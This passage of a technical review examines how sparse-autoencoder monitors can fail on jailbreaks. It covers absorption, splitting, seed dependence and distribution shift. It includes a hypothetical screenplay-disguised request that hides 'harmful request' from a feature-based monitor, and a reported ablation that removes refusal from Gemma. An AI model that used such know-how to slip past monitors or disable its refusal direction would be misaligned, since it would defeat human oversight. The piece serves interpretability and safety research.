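Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with another, absorption appeared. Absorption was partial when the relationship was looser. In one test, where the narrow concept occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, the broad feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present. A safety monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed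 strength could miss a feature that fires this weakly.

### Why "labrador" and "dog" cannot both stay

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a similar conclusion more generally. The argument starts from a dictionary that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty, with directions of length 1, and asks what must be true if no small change can lower the loss. One answer is a limit on how features may overlap. For a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature, it implies that

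−cos θ must lie in the range that (z − m)/m covers on tokens where "dog" is off

Here θ is the angle between the two directions, z is the strength of "labrador" on a token, and m is its average strength. Suppose "labrador" fires at strength 1 on 1% of tokens, so that m is 0.01. Then (z − m)/m is −1 when "labrador" is off and 99 when it is on. Because every labrador is a dog, "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so (z − m)/m can only be −1 on those tokens. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means the two features must point the same way and are therefore one feature. If "labrador" sometimes fired without "dog", the range would run from −1 to 99 and the condition would allow any angle.

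Absorption lowers the loss at any other angle. Training can tilt "labrador" towards "dog" and reduce the strength of "dog" on labradors. This reduction is always possible because "dog" is above zero whenever "labrador" fires.

Splitting and absorption can both leave a dictionary without a single feature that fires on every dog. In splitting, the dictionary drops "dog" and keeps a feature for each breed. In absorption, it keeps a "dog" feature that fires only on dogs without a breed feature of their own. Dorrell treats absorption as splitting with an extra category, "none of the other breeds".

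Dorrell checked an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations of the condition among about 14 million feature pairs on text like its training data, but some on less familiar text. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it describes an ideal L1 dictionary without the limits of a real encoder. For JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, Chanin and colleagues' measurements are better evidence.

Broad concepts are more likely to go missing from a larger dictionary. Representing the activation (4, 3) takes a total strength of 7 from features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only 5 from a single new feature along (0.8, 0.6), so the L1 penalty favors the new feature. With unlimited features, an optimal dictionary can give every distinct data point its own feature. Real dictionaries are far smaller, but the L1 penalty still pushes them toward more specific features.

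### What can stay in the error

Dorrell derives a similar condition for concepts that have no feature. Such a concept can stably remain in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each learned feature is off. A narrow concept that occurs only within a learned broad one can't remain there. For example, if the dictionary has a "dog" feature and labradors appear only where it fires, training can lower the loss by tilting that feature towards labradors. A heavier sparsity penalty lets more stay in the error.

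Harmfulness might be such a concept. A request about almost any subject can be harmful, so harmfulness varies even when a given topic feature is off. This is an extrapolation that Dorrell didn't test. The same independence from topic would also make a "harmful" feature stable if the SAE learned one, so the theory is consistent with an SAE either having or lacking that feature.

Narrow concepts can also disappear into a broad one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe. Suppose m related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present at once, and each departs from a shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. With a penalty of λ per active feature, separate features cost λm. The shared direction costs λ, plus α²m for the lost detail. It is therefore cheaper when

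λ > α²m/(m − 1)

For three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. On artificial data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings Zhang and colleagues tested. When only one concept is present at a time, m is 1 and the shared direction is never the better option. Similar concepts that often occur together are therefore at risk of merging, while breeds of dog, which usually appear one at a time, are more likely to split.

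### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues compared how often a concept appeared in the training text with whether each dictionary had a feature for it. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was close to one divided by the number of working features. By this rule, a dictionary needs roughly a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

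The number of working features can be much smaller than the size of the dictionary. In the largest dictionary in "Scaling Monosemanticity", about 65% of the 34 million features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. In the dictionary of one million features, only about 2% never fired. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times the size of this one but had only about 11 times as many working features.

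A disguise that attackers invented after the SAE was trained never appears in its training text, so the SAE won't have a dedicated feature for it. Features for common concepts, such as fiction, translation and chemistry, may still identify it in combination, as in the New York City example, unless the disguise contains something new.

### A different seed gives a different dictionary

Chance also affects which concepts get a feature, because training starts from random numbers that depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched up the features of each pair and counted two as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30%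 of them, and SAEs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run.

The features that fired least often were the least likely to recur in another run, though some common ones didn't recur either. Many of the features that didn't recur had clear meanings, so any single run probably misses concepts that another would find. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of these differences, because absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active features, while both changes made their SAEs agree more.

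Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less worrying account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. The features that almost never reappeared fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. Removing four times as many of these unstable features as stable ones still did little damage to reconstruction or prediction. The unstable features also spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, so a concept that seems to be missing from one dictionary may still be represented there by a different set of features.

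Delisle and Tan found the reverse for the 50 features whose removal does the most damage. Most of them had no counterpart in a second run. The two results may be compatible, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed features at random, and a random sample from thousands of features would contain few of those 50. Comparing several dictionaries is safer than concluding from one that the model lacks a rare concept.

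### A hypothetical: harmful requests split by topic

The following example is invented, to show how splitting could hide a jailbreak. Suppose the model has a direction h for "harmful request", and directions w, d and f for the topics weapons, drugs and fraud. It also has a direction s for "screenplay". All have length 1 and are at right angles. A small SAE might learn h as one feature. In a larger one, h has split by topic, and the features are

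(h + w)/√2, (h + d)/√2, (h + f)/√2 and s

Each feature fires when the activation extends at least 0.9 along its direction. A plain request for drug instructions has the activation h + d. The drug feature fires at 1.41. The other two topic features reach only 0.71, so they stay off, and the reconstruction is exact.

Suppose someone asks for the same instructions as a screenplay that never names its subject, and the model's activation is h + s. All three topic features reach 0.71 and stay off, while the screenplay feature fires at 1. The reconstruction is s, and the error is h. A monitor that relies on the active features would detect a harmless screenplay, although the model's activation still contains "harmful request". If k is large enough, a TopK SAE might instead activate the weapons, drugs and fraud features all at once, which would also be wrong.

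The model might still refuse, because later layers receive the full activation. The example shows what an observer would miss but doesn't explain why a jailbreak succeeds.

A dictionary may split a broad concept such as harm by topic. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on work by Templeton and colleagues, lists harm-related features from the smallest and largest Claude dictionaries by topic, including drugs, bombs and terrorism. But the list may partly reflect what people searched for, and it doesn't rule out a general harm feature alongside the narrow ones.

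The silent pieces are a prediction from the mechanism that still has to be tested. Researchers could adapt the method of the first-letter experiments. They would train a probe for harmfulness, find disguised requests that it classifies correctly, and check whether any harm-related feature fires on them. Separate experiments address the related question of whether real dictionaries lack a general refusal feature.

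### Dictionaries that keep the broad feature

If the loss rewards absorption, changing the loss may reduce it. A Matryoshka SAE changes it by training nested dictionaries. The first block of features has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first two blocks together, and so on. Broad features tend to end up in the first block. If "starts with S" didn't fire on "short", fewer features would be active, but the first block would reconstruct that word badly, because the "short" feature belongs to a later block.

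*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) tested this on artificial data in which narrow concepts appeared only with a broad one. In a standard SAE, the broad feature switched off whenever a narrow one fired, but in the Matryoshka SAE it stayed on. On standard benchmarks, Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduce absorption and splitting. They don't eliminate either, and they need more computation to train, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

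*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each narrow feature has an assigned parent and can fire only when the parent does. On GPT-2 small, this method showed much less absorption and splitting than a TopK SAE, and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. The drawback is a large number of dead features.

However, a parent feature's firing isn't always meaningful. Cao and colleagues describe a feature for times such as "morning" and "weekdays" that also fired weakly on every token that activated a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat". The usual test checks only whether the parent is on whenever the child is, so it would count the political feature as a child of the time feature. The strict rule could also cause trouble on jailbreaks, because if a broad "harmful request" feature failed to fire on a strange prompt, no feature below it could fire either.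 This follows from the design, but Cao and colleagues didn't test it on attacks.

### Concepts as curved surfaces

Another reply is that splitting a concept needn't lose anything, because many concepts are not single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, temperature and age. In Llama 3.1 8B, these form curved surfaces, or manifolds, like the circle of weekdays. The model seems to use these surfaces, because moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed its predictions smoothly.

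An SAE could represent such a surface with a few features that span the flat space around it and all fire together at different strengths, or with features that each cover their own patch. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs, including Matryoshka, and found a mixture of the two. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others covered a decade. Together the features preserved the shape of the surface, but there were many more of them than the surface has dimensions.

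This would also partly explain why the learned features depend on the seed. A surface can be tiled in many equally good ways, so two runs may learn different features and still describe the same surface. The stable regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found fit this explanation.

On this view, the fragments of "harmful request" could still hold all the information if someone reads them as a group. Bhalla and colleagues searched for such groups by looking at which features fire together and which rarely do. They recovered known surfaces for colour, temperature and political bias, and discovered one for scientific uncertainty. Comparing the features' directions, the more obvious method, didn't reveal the groups. They regard grouping as a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing, which blurs the pattern.

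They didn't look for a surface that represents harmfulness. If there is one, the SAE will have learned the features that cover it from ordinary text, and a jailbreak may produce activations on a part of the surface that such text rarely reaches. The SAE may have only coarse features there, or none, and grouping the existing features wouldn't add the missing detail.

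## What happens to a dictionary when the inputs change?

An SAE's dictionary is fixed after training, but the activations it has to describe depend on the prompt. On a prompt unlike the training text, the model may use directions the dictionary covers badly. The encoder may also pick the wrong features, or a feature may fire for something its label doesn't describe. Researchers have studied these failures mainly with foreign languages, computer code, typos and artificial data, so most of the results apply to jailbreaks only by inference.

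### How new inputs rotate a model's main directions

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, give a geometric account. They start from how much of a model's activity lies along each direction in activation space. For a direction u of length 1 and a batch of activations x, this quantity, the energy, is

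energy along u = average of (u · x)²

A few directions usually hold most of the energy. The active subspace is the space spanned by the top r of these directions, where the researcher chooses r. Lim and colleagues also describe the dictionary by the r directions along which its features are most concentrated. If new inputs shift the energy to other directions, the active subspace rotates, but the dictionary's main directions remain as they were at the end of training.

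The faithfulness gap is the distance between the active subspace on the new inputs and the dictionary's main subspace. It depends on the r angles between them:

gap² = 2 × (sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂ + … + sin²θᵣ)

The gap is zero when the subspaces coincide and √(2r) when they are at right angles.

Lim and colleagues prove a limit on how far the active subspace can rotate. Let M be the average of xxᵀ, a matrix that records the energy in every direction. Then

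gap between old and new active subspaces ≤ 2‖M(new) − M(old)‖ / g

where g is the drop in energy, on the old inputs, from the weakest direction inside the active subspace to the strongest one outside it. A small drop makes the active subspace unstable. Suppose that r is 1 and that two directions hold 5 and 4 units of energy. If new inputs move one unit from the first to the second, the second becomes the main direction, and the active subspace turns by 90 degrees. If the two had held 9 and 0 units, the same change would leave 8 and 1, and the active subspace wouldn't move at all.

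They also prove how much a gap costs. Suppose we keep only the part of each new activation that lies in the dictionary's main subspace. The extra loss is the energy this discards beyond what the best subspace of the same size would discard, and it satisfies

½(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁) × gap² ≤ extra loss ≤ ½(λ₁ − λ_d) × gap²

Here λ₁ to λ_d are the energies along the main directions of the new activations, from strongest to weakest. If the energy drops after the r-th direction, any gap increases the loss, and the bounds on that increase grow with the square of the gap.

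In the simplest case, a single direction holds all of the energy in the new activations. If the dictionary's main direction is at an angle θ to it, we keep cos θ of each activation's length and lose sin²θ of the energy. A rotation of 30 degrees loses 25% of the energy, and a rotation of 10 degrees about 3%. When other directions also hold energy, the dictionary loses less relative to the best single direction. In the example with 5 and 4 units, the main direction turned by 90 degrees, but a dictionary that still uses the old direction captures 4 of the 9 units, while the best direction would capture 5.

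Lim and colleagues tested this explanation on a small artificial network by gradually rotating and stretching its inputs. The gap and the SAE's actual reconstruction error rose together.

### What the main directions leave out

A large dictionary usually spans the whole activation space, which limits what this theory can explain. The SAE that Lim and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for 768 dimensions, so it can probably represent any direction at least partly. The theory concerns only the dominant directions, of which there were 64 in the tests on language models. Its loss also ignores which features the encoder activates, so it differs from the SAE's reconstruction error, as Lim and colleagues explain in an appendix.

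They measured the gap on three kinds of new text: web pages from after the model's training, financial filings, and prompts from HaluEval, a collection meant to draw false statements out of a model. They label the HaluEval prompts "adversarial", but these are not jailbreaks. With 64 directions, the gap can be at most 11.31. It can also be expressed as an overlap, 1 − gap²/128, which is the share of the active subspace that the dictionary's main subspace covers. The last column gives the change in the model's prediction loss after splicing.

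| Text (GPT-2 small) | Gap | Overlap | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 9.76 | 26% | – |
| Newer web pages | 9.75 | 26% | 0.019 |
| Financial filings | 10.98 | 6% | 0.009 |
| HaluEval prompts | 10.95 | 6% | 0.041 |

The model's activity clearly changed with the inputs. Its active subspace on newer web pages overlapped by 82% with the one on training text, but on the filings and the HaluEval prompts the overlap was only 17%. But the SAE's main directions matched the active subspace poorly even on training text, so we can infer little about the SAE's own gap from a limit on how far the active subspace rotates.

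The gap also poorly predicted the damage from splicing. The filings had the widest gap and the smallest change in loss, while the HaluEval prompts had almost the same gap but more than four times the change. The three kinds of text ranked in the same order with an SAE for Pythia-1.4B. A wide gap therefore shows that the model is using different directions, but we still have to measure how well the SAE reconstructs them.

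Closing the gap isn't enough either. Lim and colleagues rotated the dictionary of a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, until the gap on HaluEval was zero. A score for how strongly the model's output depended on the top 32 features fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Their proposed repair therefore also refits the features.

Applying this measure to jailbreaks would need care because energy is calculated from zero, not from the average activation, so a shift shared by all the new inputs counts as a rotation. A batch of jailbreaks with the same long template might have a wide gap because of the template alone.

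### Features that no longer fit together

Dorrell tested whether the features still relate to one another as they should, which the gap can't show. The test uses the rule from the "labrador" and "dog" example, that no feature should fire only when another does. If a pair breaks this rule on new text, that is a sign that the dictionary no longer suits its inputs.

The SAE in this test was trained on layer 8 activations from GPT-2 small, using text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Dorrell ran it on about 65,000 tokens from each of several sources and checked every pair among the roughly 3,700 features that fired often enough. No pair broke the rule on OpenWebText or English Wikipedia, but some did on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code.

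In ordinary web text, one feature responds to foreign words in English prose, such as "résumé". Others respond to English grammar words, such as "as" and "like", and when they fire, the foreign-word feature is almost always off. On French text, the foreign-word feature fires so widely that some of the grammar features never fire without it. These features then fire together in the same pattern as features for "labrador" and "dog" would, although neither concept is a kind of the other.

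On web text, one feature fires on islands and beaches, such as "Sapelo Island". On Python code, it fires inside nested indentation, and only together with a feature that responds to stray spaces in prose. Anyone relying on the labels would conclude that the program mentioned an island, which is obviously wrong. A feature that changes its meaning on a jailbreak might have a plausible label, such as "fiction" or "chemistry", so the error would be easy to miss.

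A pair can pass this test if the narrower feature fires alone on just one token, so the clean result on English Wikipedia is only weak evidence of a good fit. Failing the test shows that the dictionary isn't optimal for the new text, but not how much worse its descriptions are.

Dorrell ran two further tests, and the dictionary failed them only on code. The first started from the 25 features closest to failing and looked for larger sets of features that break a joint version of the rule. It found none on French or German, but 2 of the 25 features failed on mixed code and 3 failed on Python. The second looked for patterns in the reconstruction error that would have improved the dictionary if an existing feature had absorbed them. On code, the main such pattern ran from indentation to fragments of variable names. The full SAE failed this test narrowly, and a much smaller one with 768 features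 failed it clearly. So the dictionary left some of the structure of code in its error and misdescribed some of what it did represent.

Dorrell also applied the layer 8 SAE, unchanged, to activations from other layers on the same web text. This changes the activations without changing the words.

| Layer | FVU | Pairs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
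| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

FVU and the number of broken pairs often don't rise together. At layer 7 the error was twice as large as at layer 8, but no pair failed. At layer 10 the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation, but only three pairs failed. A few features can account for most of the failures. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 failures involved one feature. It fired on some of the first 40 tokens of each passage at layer 8 and on all of them at layer 6.

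### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Many jailbreaks combine familiar things, such as a story and a chemistry question, in an unfamiliar way. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study what goes wrong when an SAE processes a new combination of concepts it has seen separately. The encoder may rely on learned patterns of which concepts usually occur together, or the dictionary's directions may be wrong. Researchers could keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a slower search if the encoder is the problem, but they would have to train a new dictionary if its directions are wrong.

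Barin-Pacela and colleagues built artificial activations by adding up the directions of known concepts, so they knew which concepts each activation contained. There were more concepts than dimensions. In a small version with three concepts, the training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pairs concept 1 with concept 3. An encoder that learned to use concept 2 to detect concept 1 would fail the test. In the full experiments, concept 1 appeared with half of the other concepts during training and with the other half during testing.

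They then kept each SAE's dictionary D and replaced its encoder with FISTA, a standard algorithm that searches for the best strengths f for each activation separately. It minimises

½‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

FISTA doesn't learn from examples, so it can't have learned which concepts tend to occur together. If the encoder were the main problem, replacing it with FISTA should have helped a great deal.

Replacing the SAEs' encoders with FISTA made little difference. The score matches each feature to a true concept and averages the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. Most of the SAEs scored about 0.15 to 0.4 with either encoder. FISTA scored about 0.75 to 0.95 with a dictionary from a classical method that alternates between improving the strengths and improving the directions, and nearly 1 with the true directions. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the concepts,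 and the SAEs' dictionaries were the main obstacle.

The SAEs' mistakes were severe when there were many concepts. With 5,000 concepts, 10 of them present at a time, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 features, but only about one was correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number of features, but only 3% of them were correct. With 100 concepts, the TopK SAE did much better, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. The classical method also failed at 5,000 concepts, so it isn't a ready replacement for SAEs at the scale of a language model.

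The encoder still seems to contribute to the failure. In a broader comparison across different numbers of concepts, replacing it brought some improvement, most of all on new combinations. The change of inputs was not the only cause either, since a dictionary with wrong directions does badly even on familiar combinations, and new combinations make the problem worse.

The slower search that Engels and colleagues tried on a Gemma Scope SAE also helped little. However, they used ordinary text and could measure only reconstruction, because nobody knows Gemma's true concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, but only on ordinary text classification. They know of no public benchmark that withholds particular combinations of concepts in natural language, so their evidence of failure on new combinations comes only from artificial data.

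A similar benchmark for jailbreaks seems possible. Researchers could train an SAE on text that includes screenplays and requests for dangerous instructions, but never the two together, then test it on the combination. If the probe test suggested earlier showed that the harm-related features did not activate, they could try a slower search through the same dictionary. Finding a harm-related feature only through that search would suggest that the encoder had missed it.

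### What typos do to the feature list

Typos are a useful test because they change a text's appearance but mostly preserve its meaning. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. They also trained SAEs on the model's activations from the same stories. The stories should contain almost no typos, so typos are new to both the model and the SAEs. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo can't change how a word divides into tokens.

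The researchers altered a chosen share of the words in a text by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one near it on the keyboard, or changing the capitalisation. They then counted how many different features fired anywhere in the text. The count rose almost linearly with the share of altered words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features fired at layer 6 than on the clean text.

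This figure shows that the same story, with the same number of characters, produced a longer list of concepts. It differs from L0, which counts the active features per token. The total for a whole text could rise without any single token activating more features, if different tokens activated a wider variety of them.

Suresh and colleagues also combine the error and the active features into one number, the energy score, which is unrelated to the energy in Lim and colleagues' geometry:

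score = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the training text. The second part adds up the strengths of the active features, fᵢ, and gives more weight to rare ones. The weight depends on pᵢ, the share of training examples on which feature i fires. With natural logarithms, the weight is zero for a feature that fires on half of the examples, 4.6 for one that fires on 1 in 100, and 6.9 for one that fires on 1 in 1,000. The score therefore rises when the SAE reconstructs an activation badly or when rare features fire strongly.

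With typos in half the words, the mean score at layer 6 rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, with typos in 80% of the words, it rose from 771.8 to 858.9. The scores for clean and altered text overlapped more in Llama, probably because its much larger training set contained many typos.

The total score doesn't show how much each part contributed to the rise. If s is on the same scale as the squared error it divides, the error of a typical training activation adds only about 1 to its score, so nearly all of a score in the hundreds comes from the features. Two prompts can also have the same score with different contributions from error and features, so a study of coverage should report the two parts separately.

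The score was at least consistent between training runs. Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs from three other random starting points and got nearly identical score distributions, although individual features differ from run to run. A monitor that only detects that something is unusual may therefore be more reliable than one that depends on a particular feature.

### Did the model change, or only its description?

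Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious and conclude that the model itself infers concepts that aren't in the text. Typos in 5% of the words in a question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more features fired on the altered questions.

The energy score also predicted which texts were useful for further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on texts with typos, training on those that scored above the 70th percentile led to a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the lowest-scoring tenth. This suggests that the score reflects something the model hadn't yet learned, and not only a weakness of the SAE.

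However, some of the extra features could still come from the SAE. Like Dorrell's island feature, they may fire because the dictionary has no better feature for an unfamiliar activation. The small GPT-2 and its SAEs learned from the same clean stories, so we would expect more features under either explanation. Training another SAE on the same model's activations from text with typos could help separate the two. Extra features that disappeared with the new dictionary would have come from the old one, while any that remained would be more likely to reflect the model.

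Suresh and colleagues face the same question when they use these features to study jailbreaks. If more features are active during an attack, the attack may be confusing the model, or the dictionary may just be describing the model's activations poorly.

### Larger errors and extra features

A poor fit can show up as a larger error or as extra active features, depending partly on how many features are allowed to be active at once. Suppose a dictionary has three features at right angles to one another, and a new concept produces an activation of length 3 that extends equally along all of them. Reconstructing it exactly requires all three features, each at a strength of about 1.73.

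| Features allowed | Squared length unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 0% |

The dictionary lacks the new concept in all three cases. When only one feature is allowed, the large error shows that the concept is missing. When three are allowed, the error is zero, but the list shows three familiar concepts instead of the new one. A low error therefore doesn't show good coverage, because an SAE can achieve it by combining features unrelated to the input. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that the wrong features give a wrong explanation "regardless of reconstruction fidelity".

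SAEs with an L1 penalty or a JumpReLU threshold can activate more features on an unusual token. A TopK SAE activates a fixed number of features on each token, so an unfamiliar concept can only increase the error or displace other features. Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs with an L1 penalty for this reason.

If one wrong feature replaces one right feature and points in nearly the same direction, the error stays low and the list stays the same length. To find such a feature, someone has to look at what it fires on in the new text, as Dorrell did with the island feature.

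The signs can also appear when the dictionary covers the input well. A jailbreak that sets up a fictional world, gives the model a character and lists a dozen rules contains more concepts than a one-line request, so even a perfect dictionary would need more features to describe it. Comparing the jailbreak with the bare request would not separate the effect of this added content from any failure of the dictionary. A better comparison is a harmless request inside the same template, with the same story, character and rules.

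## Does a dictionary trained on ordinary text capture refusal?

Researchers can test a dictionary by checking how well it reproduces the refusal direction. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using two SAEs that differed only in their training text. The usual scores were fairly close, but the SAE trained on ordinary text spread refusal over dozens of features. Results from later studies of larger models seem to conflict with this, since dictionaries trained on ordinary text transferred quite well to chat models.

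### One SAE design, two kinds of text

Kissane and colleagues trained both SAEs on the residual stream of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a half-billion-parameter chat model, about halfway through its 24 layers. Each was a ReLU SAE with 32,768 features, trained with the same settings on 400 million tokens. The text came from the Pile for one and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of real chatbot conversations, for the other. The researchers wrapped each Pile document in Qwen's chat format, as if it were a user's message, so the training data for both SAEs included the formatting tokens that surround a request.

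| Training text | Test text | Variance explained | Active features per token | Rise in prediction loss after splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 81.2% | 57 | 0.39 |
| The Pile | Chats | 75.4% | 75 | 0.50 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 80.8% | 63 | 0.28 |
| Chats | The Pile | 74.2% | 71 | 0.62 |

Each SAE did about six percentage points worse than the other on the kind of text the other was trained on. This difference is modest enough that someone choosing between them for work on chats might not have worried about it.

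The refusal test gave a much larger difference. Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, at the last token of each prompt. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and subtracted the average reconstructions instead. Since a reconstruction is Df + c, the offset c cancels, and the SAE's version of the refusal direction is

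r̂ = D × (mean f on harmful − mean f on harmless)

Each feature therefore contributes according to how much more strongly it fires on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The researchers ranked the features by the size of this difference, took the top k, and refitted their weights to match the true refusal direction as closely as possible. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

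That single feature fires on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The second does the same, often for sexual content. The third fires at the end of harmless requests and counts against refusal. The Pile SAE's third feature is similar, but its first two are much harder to connect with refusal. One often fires at the end of a chatbot's reply, and the other fires on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

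### Why the usual scores were so close

The variance an SAE explains is an average over every token, but the refusal direction comes from one token per prompt. Suppose 1 token in 200 is such a token, and an SAE explains none of the variance on these tokens and 80% on the rest. If every token has the same variance, the average falls only from 80% to 79.6%.

The usual scores also don't measure how an SAE divides a concept among its features. Forty features that add up to the refusal direction reconstruct it as well as one feature would, provided that the SAE can activate them all at once. A gap of six points could therefore accompany no difference on refusal or a very large one.

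Kissane and colleagues think the cause is rarity. Harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than harmful subjects, and rare concepts tend not to get features of their own. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction fits this explanation, because it often fires on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" rather than specifically at the end of a request. A news report about a bombing would probably activate it too.

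### Training text mattered more than the model

An SAE can be unsuited to a chat model because it was trained on the wrong text or on the wrong model. To separate these causes, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which has no chat fine-tuning. They used the same two datasets and formatting, and compared all four SAEs against the chat model's refusal direction.

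The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. It also had a feature closer to that direction than any in the Pile SAE. A chat-model SAE trained only on the users' instructions, with a quarter as many tokens, also reconstructed the direction better than the Pile SAE did.

These results come from one very small model and one SAE per setting. Dictionaries vary with the random seed, so another run might need 20 or 50 features to match the best chat feature. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the SAEs trained on chats did better on both versions of the model.

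### Evidence that dictionaries carry over

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B using Gemma Scope SAEs trained on the base version. To check whether these SAEs were suitable for the chat model, they fine-tuned copies of the ones for layers 12 to 16 on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The refusal direction reconstructed by the original SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction, compared with 0.98 for the fine-tuned SAE.

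Yeo and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement, but it looks larger in terms of squared length. A cosine of 0.86 leaves 26% of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for, while a cosine of 0.98 leaves 4%. The fine-tuned SAEs also did better when spliced into the model. On replies written by the chat model, they raised the prediction loss by only 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for the original SAEs. All of these SAEs scored 98% or more on the older, more lenient scale.

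In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested more models. They trained TopK SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using two billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. Switching the test text to LMSYS conversations raised the FVU by about 5%, and switching to the chat version of the model added another 2 to 3%. Here too, the change of text had a larger effect than the change of model, although both effects were small. The Qwen SAEs barely got worse, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

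They attribute the small losses to feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features fire instead of creating new ones. They compared the base and chat versions of each model on identical text and kept the tokens where the two activations clearly differed. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured part of what fine-tuning changed. It used largely different features to do this, since the two versions of a model shared only about 18 to 67 of the 100 features active on a token.

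This supports feature drift but isn't conclusive. A fixed dictionary can describe a new activation only with the features it already has, so the test couldn't have found a new feature. A direction that fine-tuning created would appear in the reconstruction error, which was still large compared with the change itself.

The case study on refusal is stronger evidence. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features whose strength rose most on harmful prompts, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible. Removing the chat model's approximation while the model ran cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, which matched the effect of removing the true refusal direction. Removing the base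 model's approximation left about 70% of replies safe. Adding the chat model's approximation on harmless requests made the model refuse about half the time.

So a dictionary trained without a chat model or chat data contained features that could control refusal, but it took dozens of them. With 16 or fewer, the approximation was too poor to control refusal in both tests.

### Where the disagreement comes from

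The papers disagree mostly because they use different metrics. Yeo and colleagues let the SAE use every active feature, while Galichin and colleagues measured how closely a limited number of features could approximate the refusal direction. The last column below is the squared cosine, or the share of the refusal direction's squared length that each approximation recovers. All four rows are for Gemma 2 2B.

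| Study | Dictionary | Features used | Cosine | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues | Ordinary text | All active | 0.86 | 74% |
| Yeo and colleagues | Fine-tuned on chats | All active | 0.98 | 96% |
| Galichin and colleagues | Ordinary text | Top 8 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Galichin and colleagues | Ordinary text | Top 64 | 0.51 | 26% |

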